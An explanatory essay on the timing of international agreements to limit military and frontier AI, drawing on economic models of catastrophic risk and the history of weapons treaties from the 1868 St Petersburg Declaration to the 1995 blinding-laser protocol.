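# When to Negotiate International Limits on AI: The Costs of Acting Too Early and Too Late

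## Early and late agreements, and why AI is hard to time

States that want to limit a dangerous technology by agreement can negotiate before it is in wide use or wait until its effects are plain. In Vienna on 13 October 1995, states adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law counts 110 parties to it as of July 2024. States acted later on poison gas. Armies used it on a large scale in 1915, states banned its use in 1925, and the Chemical Weapons Convention outlawed its production and possession only in 1993. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, cites these dates as evidence that states have had decades between the arrival of a weapon and its full control.

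Governments now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). Armies already use some AI applications, and companies keep replacing the most capable general systems with stronger ones. An agreement reached today might stop useful work or restrict the wrong thing. If governments wait ten years, their armies and economies might already depend on whatever the agreement tries to limit.

### Kinds and stages of arms control

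Arms control means agreements by which states limit the research, development, production, possession or use of weapons. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre include agreements that limit only a single feature, application or delivery vehicle, and they sort agreements by the stage at which they apply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the technology behind the weapon. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions don't restrict the underlying technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the finished weapon. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear arms, allowed the weapons but capped their number. Other rules govern only how armies use a weapon in war, or forbid its use entirely. States have also shown restraint without a treaty, as when the United States and the Soviet Union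 held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War under a tacit understanding.

The stage of a weapon's life that a rule restricts is separate from when states agree on the rule. States adopted the laser protocol early, though it prohibits use, the last stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention came late and covers stages as early as production. Some combinations of stage and date make little sense, however. Denying a technology to states that lack it works only while few states have it, and a cap on numbers makes little sense before there are weapons to count.

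The timing of agreements can also be divided more finely than into early and late. In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic, a peace researcher at the University of Hamburg, distinguished rules made before a weapon has been used in battle, rules made while it is new and in limited use, and rules made after long and wide use. An early agreement, reached before the thing it limits is in wide use, can fall in either of the first two periods; a late agreement falls in the last. Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that the best chance comes within the first period, in a short "viability window" when states expect a battle-ready version soon but nobody has yet used one.

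For some weapons it is hard to say which period applies. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. By that definition the category is old. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, traces automatic target-finding to an American torpedo of 1943 that homed in on the sound of submarines. A narrower definition, limited to recent AI-guided drones, would make the category new but already in use. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* attributes daily casualties in Ukraine to these weapons.

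### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is difficult comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). This is the Collingridge dilemma, and its two halves are now called the information problem and the power problem.

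Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Today everyone can see these effects, but they are very hard to alter because of entrenchment. People, firms and other technologies have come to depend on the car, so changing it requires changing many other things.

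Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved. He considered better forecasting hopeless, so his remedy was to keep technologies controllable. Decision-makers should prefer decisions whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could undo at little expense, and they should keep several technical options open. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the features he found in technologies that resist correction: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. The largest AI systems have at least the last two, since they need thousands of specialised chips and very large sums to train.

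Croy finds a gap in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that kind of foresight. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car. The objection applies to treaties too. An agreement that parties can easily revise may also be easy to weaken, and negotiators need some estimate of what lies ahead to judge whether the flexibility is worth that risk.

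Experience supports Croy's milder reading. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but that industrial democracies have often overcome it. When a new technology does harm by familiar means, such as a known pollutant, regulators can act without fully understanding the technology. In nuclear power and aviation, the risks are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent operators can build in layers of safeguards. Regulation usually started late and caught up, though Parson counts this as success only where natural systems can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The hard cases are those where the harm works through a newly identified mechanism, where it depends on how people and governments respond,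 or where the technology is diffuse and weakly defined. AI is plainly a diffuse technology, and its military risks depend heavily on how rival governments respond.

Those successes also came within states, where a government could impose the rule once it had decided to. Altmann, in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, observes that no authority above states regulates military technology, so every restriction depends on voluntary agreement. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also counted competition between nations as a separate obstacle, because rivals concentrate on moving faster along one path and stop looking for others. The power problem may therefore arise earlier between states than within one, before the technology is part of daily life anywhere.

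### What "too early" and "too late" can mean

Critics may call an agreement premature for quite different reasons. One is that it could sacrifice benefits. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives the example of American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. Eguiluz and colleagues note that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan similarly cautions against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Limits on autonomous weapons might even sacrifice a humanitarian benefit, because some supporters expect these weapons to be more precise than human soldiers and to spare civilians.

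An early rule may also fail to prevent the harm it targets. According to Kempf (2026), in *International Law and the Problem of Modern Armaments, 1860s–1970s*, when states banned small explosive bullets in 1868, other bullets were already about as destructive. Governments may also reject a sound rule. For almost a decade before 1995, they turned down proposals on blinding lasers because they regarded the weapon as science fiction. A ban may also push work out of sight, into more permissive countries, as Chesterman warns of civilian innovation, or into undeclared military programmes. That danger is greatest where the parties cannot check one another's compliance.

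These problems have different remedies. A narrower rule can preserve benefits. A rule about purpose guards against wrong guesses about design. The laser protocol, for example, prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but sets no limit on a laser's power. Neither remedy helps when governments refuse to negotiate at all. For that problem, Renic proposes waiting until the weapon is close enough for officials to take it seriously, which gives up some of the time that an early start was meant to gain.

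"Too late" also has several meanings. The plainest is that people have already died. Another is entrenchment, which in the military case means that commanders have built the weapon into their forces and rely on it for defence. Lamberth and Scharre see this as the main argument for acting early, since states give up less when they ban a weapon that no army yet depends on. A separate problem is that the weapon may have spread. Two superpowers could settle most questions of Cold War arms control between themselves, but once many states hold a weapon, many must agree. A late agreement also may not remove the military demand for the weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the 2025 withdrawals from the conventions on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines as unprecedented.

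An agreement is too late in the most serious sense when one state has an advantage that nobody can undo. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers a possible period in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. It argues that early action can change who holds power during such a period, in a way that would be hard to change later. States banned poison gas after it had killed soldiers and entered arsenals, so harm and entrenchment do not rule out a late agreement, but a lasting and decisive advantage might rule one out, because the state that held it would have little reason to bargain. A rival also has reason to distrust an early agreement, because it could lock in the lead of whoever is ahead when the parties sign.

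### Features of AI that bear on timing

AI is a general-purpose technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and liken a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring that there should be no industrialisation. AI therefore has no single date of first use. Software that sorts satellite images, a drone that picks its own targets and a model that helps to plan a cyber attack all mature at different times, so a negotiation that is early for one will be late for another.

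AI is also dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military ends. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats this as the most important barrier to coordination, because restricting military AI would mean restricting economic AI, which would greatly reduce a nation's productivity. If that is right, the power problem can arise through the civilian economy before any army has fielded the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre offer a partial reply from history. States regulated poison gas and submarines without closing their chemical plants or giving up engines, and where the rules failed, they failed because of how the weapons worked in war. This reply is persuasive for distinct weapons but less so for general AI models, which, as Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge, have capabilities relevant to cyber, chemical or biological attack by default.

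Private firms do most AI development, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons themselves and knew what they had when they negotiated. Chesterman notes that a small number of companies decide what the most advanced AI will be, how quickly to build it, with what safeguards and when to release it. States keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, so they can act. But officials may learn of a new capability after the company does, and a signed agreement doesn't limit AI development until each government has bound its own firms.

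Finally, AI and expectations about it both change quickly. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computation used to train leading models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites a 2023 survey in which experts, taken together, put even odds on machines doing all tasks better than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. Negotiators who had based their timetable on the earlier survey would have needed to revise it within a year.

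Speed also affects an agreement after it is signed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months because its stock of computing hardware has kept growing, even though the capability gap is unchanged. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and respond. The numbers are illustrative and assume that computing capacity doubles every six months, but the effect requires only that hardware keep accumulating during the pause.

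### Military applications and frontier AI

International limits on AI could cover military applications, such as autonomous weapons, or frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two are easy to confuse. In a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, Chesterman remarks that separate communities of experts discuss civilian, military and advanced AI. This separation has some justification, because the right time to negotiate may differ.

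Military applications of AI resemble the weapons covered by earlier treaties in that states can name a particular use and forbid it. Because states command the forces involved, a ban can still have an effect after armies own the weapon. According to Chesterman, a rule against AI in nuclear command and control is gaining support. Many governments, however, have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathize with its cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the norms that states settle on now could still influence how far countries build up drone armies later.

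With frontier AI, the earliest stages matter most. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which few organisations can afford and which outsiders might be able to track. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. Someone may also publish or steal the model, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked online. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that controls on computing power work best at the training stage and lose much of their effect afterwards. A limit on access to any one generation of models is therefore most useful before or during training, when nobody can yet test what the finished model can do.

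## What is gained and lost by waiting for evidence

Governments that put off a limit on AI expect to know more later. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives "option value". The usual example is a firm considering whether to build a factory it could never resell. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) summarises the standard theory, in which a firm facing an irreversible investment and a very uncertain return will probably do best to delay, and the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake.

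Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence could change the decision and arrives while the alternatives are still available. A government gains nothing from further study if it would refuse a treaty whatever it learned. It also gains nothing if it learns of a weapon's dangers after the harm has become permanent or its army has come to depend on the weapon.

Both sides of the AI debate can argue for waiting for evidence. One side would hold back the technology until there is evidence that it is safe, while the other would hold back the limit until there is evidence that the technology is dangerous. Much therefore depends on whether states could more easily reverse the mistake of limiting safe technology or that of leaving dangerous technology unlimited.

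### A worked example

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these considerations trade off. Suppose a single decision-maker can either adopt a limit now or wait for the evidence. A decision-maker who waits adopts the limit only if the danger turns out to be real.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | benefits that a limit forgoes | 10 |
| H | harm if a danger goes unchecked | 200 |
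| p | chance that the danger is real | 0.2 |
| m | chance that an early rule misses the danger | 0.4 |
| h | harm suffered while waiting, if the danger is real | 10 |
| s | chance that a late limit still works | varies |

The expected loss from acting now is C + pmH. The decision-maker gives up the benefits, C, for certain, and still suffers the harm, H, if the danger is real (probability p) and the rule misses it (probability m), as the 1868 ban on small explosive bullets did. With these numbers, the expected loss is 10 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 200, or 26.

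The expected loss from waiting is p(h + C + (1 − s)H). If there is no danger, the decision-maker loses nothing by waiting. If there is, the decision-maker suffers some harm in the meantime, then gives up the benefits anyway, and suffers the full harm if the late limit fails. When the chance that a late limit works, s, is 0.8, the expected loss from waiting is 12, and waiting is clearly better than acting now. When s is 0.3, the expected loss is 32, and waiting is worse. The two choices have the same expected loss when s is 0.45.

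That break-even point is below 0.6, the early rule's chance of hitting its target. Waiting can be the better choice even when a late limit is somewhat less likely to work, because in four cases out of five there is no danger and waiting preserves the benefits. This advantage shrinks as H rises. If H were 2,000, the break-even point would be 0.585, and the decision would depend almost entirely on whether an early or a late limit was more likely to work. If H stayed at 200 and the chance of danger fell to 0.05, the expected loss would be at most 11 from waiting and 14 from acting now, so waiting would be better even if a late limit could never work.

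The decision-maker can also prepare while waiting. Suppose that spending 2 on inspection methods and draft rules raises s from 0.3 to 0.7. Waiting then costs 16, for a total of 18, which is less than acting now or waiting unprepared. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, makes a similar case for building the capacity to govern AI before anyone knows whether the strongest systems will need it.

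In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. He reasons that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. The spending figure covers every kind of risk reduction, and preparing a treaty would be a small part of that.

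### What other states change

The model is highly simplified. It assumes that the evidence will be conclusive when it comes, but governments may interpret the same incident differently. It considers only one limit, although a narrower one would forgo less. It also treats p and H as known, but people disagree about both.

The model's most serious omission is other states. In the model, one decision-maker bears every cost and can impose the limit at will. An international limit works only if other states sign it and comply, so s depends on their choices. Each state's C also differs from C for the world as a whole. If a limit removes the leader's advantage over a rival, that is a loss for the leader but a gain for the rival.

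In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. The winner takes nearly everything, and if the technology goes wrong both suffer the same catastrophe. Even the prospect of a very large catastrophe doesn't make them hold back, because a player who waits is still exposed to the catastrophe that the rival may cause. The risk is the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Both deploy too soon, even when the expected result is negative. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the catastrophe grows. He also concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race, which weakens the case for waiting for a warning to bring governments to negotiate.

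These results rest on the strong assumptions that the player who comes second gets almost nothing and that each player expects the other to press on regardless. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before a race has begun. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from AI that doesn't act as its makers intended exceeds the advantage of being first. If each model is right about its own stage, restraint is easier to agree on before the race starts. Tan proposes to make whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, and to share the winner's gains. Sharing would restore some of the value of waiting, because the player who came second would no longer lose everything.

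### Why learning can favour slow adoption

Economists have studied the same choice within a single economy, where a government can impose its decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With some probability, the new technology leads to a "disaster" that does damage in every sector using it. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability at that point, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

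Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever happen. In the paper's numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

A planner should let a sector adopt the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the current chance of disaster, the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and the size of the lasting damage. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt first, and the others follow as confidence grows. One example assumes that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back, that the damage is between one and five times a sector's output, and that the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. Full adoption takes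 about 40 years under these assumptions.

If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because it also makes the technology more damaging, and because it gives future output more weight in the calculation, so a short delay matters less. This result holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors with smaller damage, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

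The case for slow adoption also depends on how people learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about it over time, no matter how few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they leave to future work the case where people learn from early use. If people learn about the danger mainly by using the technology, slowing its adoption also delays the evidence.

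In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model two ways of learning about a technology. Scaling it up reveals what it does, but may irreversibly spread something dangerous. Waiting may also reveal dangers, but it delays the gains. They also assume that the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. In their model, the policy with the best guaranteed result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Scaling up slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. A regulator can revise such a cap alone, but states that set an international cap would have to agree on each revision or authorise somebody to make it.

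Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature. They argue that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is stronger, because a pause would have delayed that knowledge. The absence of significant harm so far is weaker evidence about a danger that is expected to grow with capability.

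The economist Joshua Gans finds more reason to wait, because remedies applied after the harm, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability requires a court that can make the responsible party pay, and rival states seldom accept such a court in military matters. Liability also cannot remedy a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

### How much risk faster progress might justify

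Other models weigh the benefits of AI against the risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and that each year of its use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones describes the risk figures as made up and uses them to find out what the model's conclusions depend on.

How long it is best to use an AI that could cause extinction depends on the yearly risk and on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people who already have plenty. With a yearly risk of 1% and logarithmic utility, a common assumption, the best policy is to use the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the best policy is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of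 extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best policy in both cases is never to start.

Health gains raise the acceptable risk more than wealth gains do. In a second version of the model, society decides whether to accept a one-time risk of extinction. With the same coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk is about 5% if AI only speeds up growth. It rises to just 7% if AI makes consumption infinite, but to 29% if AI speeds up growth and also halves the death rate. Longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk.

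Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting, though he notes that delay may be best for as long as the risk can still be lowered. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes up that possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when to launch AI far beyond human ability if the only aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they could expect about 1,400 years, because medicine would hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, any risk of extinction below 97% would be worth accepting.

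When waiting makes the launch safer, the best delay depends on how fast safety improves. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 1% a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is zero, because too many people would die of other causes before the risk fell much. At 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. At 50% a year, it is about four, because the work is soon done.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the actual system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests are informative, it is better still to keep working until the results are good enough than to fix a launch date in advance. This advice assumes that someone can stop at the right moment, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing.

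Bostrom's results also depend on whose lives count. The paper leaves out future people, none of whom would live if humanity went extinct. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be right in theory if those lives count and the delay reduces the risk of extinction.

Gan, who also modelled the pause between two AI powers, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). The regulator in this model wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1% without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, figures that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

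Without further safety work, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. On Gan's central estimate of how productive safety research is, meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as that, no policy could satisfy both limits. Under somewhat better conditions, a policy of doing only safety research at first and then following the full-speed path can satisfy both. In the least favourable case where this works, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator could rely on the central estimate, customers would lose 4.1% under the cheapest policy of this kind.

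The difference between those costs gives some idea of what better evidence is worth. In Gan's model, unlike in Bostrom's preferred plan, a pause may come too late, because it cannot undo risks already taken. But the model represents the rival only as a deadline, so it cannot show how the rival would respond to the pause.

### Forgone benefits and the precautionary reply

The case against early limits starts with the people who would die during a delay. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, a limit that delayed it by even a year would lead to a great many deaths. It would also postpone economic growth, though the economy, unlike the people who died, may recover after the delay. At Jones's 10% growth a year instead of the usual 2%, an economy would be almost 50%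 larger after five years than it would otherwise be.

Early limits could also delay more advanced AI that might help to counter new biological weapons or avoid wars, and Bostrom warns that a pause would prolong the world's exposure to such dangers. Tan cites analysts who regard rigorous safety testing as too great a burden for the United States in its competition with China. Bostrom also suggests that if a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. In the worked example, a badly timed early limit could lower s.

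Eguiluz and colleagues dispute the size of these losses. They argue that well-designed regulation helps innovation, and cite aviation as an example. In 1959 a passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1-in-25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. Rules grew stricter, and the odds in the United States and Europe are now about 1 in 29 million. The example suggests that an industry can thrive under safety rules. But regulators learned much of what they know from accidents, so aviation is a better argument that regulation does little harm to industry than that it should come early.

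The precautionary argument against waiting is that some accidents leave no chance to learn from them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, even though nobody can say how likely that is. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. The paper regards this as a general principle of international law but acknowledges that lawyers still debate its exact content. A duty to act also doesn't settle how strict a limit should be or what it should cover.

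The two sides could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about whether to wait for evidence. Druzin and colleagues reject the premise that uncertainty is a reason to wait. Bostrom rejects the premise that holding AI back is safe, because people keep dying in the meantime, and deaths from a delayed cure are as irreversible as any others. Those who would wait must also assume that evidence will come while governments can still act on it, whereas those who favour precaution fear that the first conclusive evidence will be the catastrophe itself.

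The disagreement matters much less for a limit that gives up few of AI's benefits. A rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, for example, would delay no cure and hardly affect growth. If C in the worked example falls from 10 to 1, the loss from acting now is 17, and waiting loses less only if a late limit has more than a 0.63 chance of working, slightly better than the early rule's 0.6.

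## Weapons rules made before and after first use

The choice between an early limit and a late one depends on how often early rules miss the danger and how often late ones still work. Weapons law provides some evidence on both, although governments have seldom tried to regulate a weapon before armies had used it much. Three attempts with very different outcomes make a useful comparison: the 1868 ban on explosive bullets, the limits on bombing from the air that began in 1899, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers.

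### Explosive and expanding bullets

Small arms changed little in the century before the 1840s and then changed quickly. *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* (Maartje Abbenhuis, 2026) traces a new era of gun violence to a bullet design of the 1850s. In 1863 Russian engineers made a small exploding bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons (Sean Watts, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, 2015). By 1867 they had a version that exploded on contact with soft tissue, and so inside a person.

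A conference called by Tsar Alexander II produced the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which nineteen states eventually joined. The parties renounced explosive or incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams and condemned weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men", a principle that later treaties repeated. Humanitarian concern was probably not their only motive. Russia may have feared a race in exploding bullets that it could not afford. Britain secured a clause limiting the ban to wars between the parties, which left its forces free to use the bullets in colonial wars.

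In the 1890s a British works at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded in the body instead of exploding. The army wanted the bullet because its new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. The government pointed out that the 1868 ban covered only explosive bullets, but it had more trouble answering critics in Parliament who said the new bullet violated the spirit of the ban.

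Most states at the Hague peace conference of 1899 agreed to give up bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. Britain and the United States objected that armies would adopt larger calibres instead. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, added that colonial opponents kept charging after two or three ordinary bullets had hit them. Other delegations favoured the ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain. Britain accepted it in 1907. The United States never joined, though it has indicated it would apply the rule in wars between states.

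The 1868 ban did not cover expanding bullets, but it made the later ban on them easier to win. Delegates could hold Britain to language it had already approved, and they did not have to start by persuading anyone that a bullet could be unlawful because of the wound it makes.

Scholars disagree about how well the 1868 ban has held up. Some hold that states have hardly challenged it, while Watts reports that it is now widely regarded as obsolete. Several states fielded exploding rounds for use against light armoured vehicles, and the statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of expanding bullets as a war crime but not the use of exploding ones. The 400-gram limit has lost much of its force, but a narrower rule survives, even in the American interpretation, that nobody may design a bullet specifically to explode inside a person.

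The ban on expanding bullets has held better among armies, but few delegates considered that these bullets could be safer for bystanders. Lamberth and Scharre note that police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another.

### Bombing from the air

The Hague delegates of 1899 also agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, but only for five years. They objected to balloons as inaccurate, and they expected more accurate, steerable ones soon. The time limit would let them reconsider once they knew more.

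By 1907 governments had learned enough to see where their own advantages lay, and they found it harder to agree. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed a general renewal of the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons. Britain had refused to ratify that ban when Lord Wolseley was urging the army to explore such bombing to make up for its small numbers. By the time of the 1907 conference, it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported an extension. The conference produced a new declaration, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia never ratified it.

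An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aircraft in November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War, every major belligerent had bombed cities. A commission of jurists drafted rules in 1923 against bombing to terrorise civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed to abolish bombers, but other states rejected the idea, partly because civil aircraft could do some of the same work. States did not agree on formal rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977.

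Defenders of early regulation still find some value in this record because law builds on earlier law. They argue that people should judge a rule by both its immediate effect and what later negotiators make of it. In 1915, France justified its first large air raid on German factories by claiming that the factories made poison gas, an excuse it would not have needed if it had felt no constraint. The League of Nations invoked the unadopted 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of towns in Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings.

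These examples show that the early rules stayed in use as arguments, but not that the rules of 1977 would have been weaker or later without them, since the destruction of cities in the Second World War gave states ample reason to act. The claim that the early rules strengthened or hastened later ones is also hard to test, because a defender can describe almost any failed rule as the foundation of something later. The rules of 1899 and 1907 mostly failed to protect people in the two wars that followed.

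### Blinding lasers

The campaign against blinding lasers took about two decades. Sweden proposed a ban during the talks that led to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose parties can add protocols by consensus. Other states rejected the proposal. Some doubted that blinding was worse than other battlefield injuries, and some worried that a ban would affect the lasers armies use to measure distance and mark targets. Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland.

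As late as January 1995, the American delegate said that a protocol banning blinding lasers would create difficulties for legitimate lasers that outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Early that year, two types of laser suitable for use against people went on sale. After Human Rights Watch and others lobbied in Washington, the Department of Defense reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. States adopted the ban in October. It entered into force on 30 July 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998).

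The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. Parties may not transfer such weapons and must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid blinding people with other lasers. The ban does not cover incidental blindness from lawful uses, so armies could keep lasers for disabling sensors and optical equipment. Watts cites a report that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, and most such systems seem to have been meant for that purpose.

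The ban on blinding lasers may be a weaker example of a successful early rule than people often suggest. A 1997 CIA document says that Iranian soldiers suffered more than 4,000 eye injuries from Iraqi lasers in the war of 1980–88, enough to indicate that Iraq had used some of the lasers deliberately to cause casualties. If so, the ban came after some use, though before wide use. It is also uncertain how much restraint the protocol has caused, since the great powers gave up a weapon they had little interest in and kept related ones they wanted more.

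### How early rules missed

The 1899 ban on gas is the standard example of a rule that new methods evaded. In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it. The declaration's wording did not cover the attack because they fired no projectiles. The words "sole object" also excluded shells that scattered both gas and metal fragments from the ban.

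Closing the gap in the declaration's wording might have removed Germany's excuse in 1915, but it would probably not have kept gas out of the war. According to the introduction reprinted by lagen.nu in *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899*, the declaration applied older customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering to one particular weapon. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 also contained a general ban on poison, so a government that wanted to respect the law had good reason not to release gas from cylinders. The declaration did cover gas shells, yet the belligerents fired as many as 66 million of them, by the estimate that Watts quotes.

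The rule about towns failed for another reason. In 1907 states forbade the bombardment "by whatever means" of undefended towns. This made sense on land, where an army can occupy an undefended town without shelling it, but aircraft cannot occupy a town. A city with a few guns also counted as defended, even if the guns could do little against bombers. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that the delegates did not foresee how weak air defences would be.

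Governments held submarines to a rule made for surface ships, which required a warship to give warning and bring the crew to safety before sinking a merchant ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this gave up its main protection, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could then sink it. Germany tried to obey the rule early in the First World War, then stopped.

After that war, states wrote the same requirement into a draft treaty in 1922, a treaty in 1930 and a protocol in 1936. The public strongly favoured limits. Watts records that the American delegation in 1922 received 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraints on submarines and 4,000 supporting their free use. But Britain mainly wanted to protect its surface fleet. After failing to get submarines abolished, it supported a humanitarian rule that would have made them nearly useless against trade. No major naval power obeyed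 the rule in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken it but did not punish him for that. This late agreement was made with full knowledge of how submarines worked, but it did no better than the early ones.

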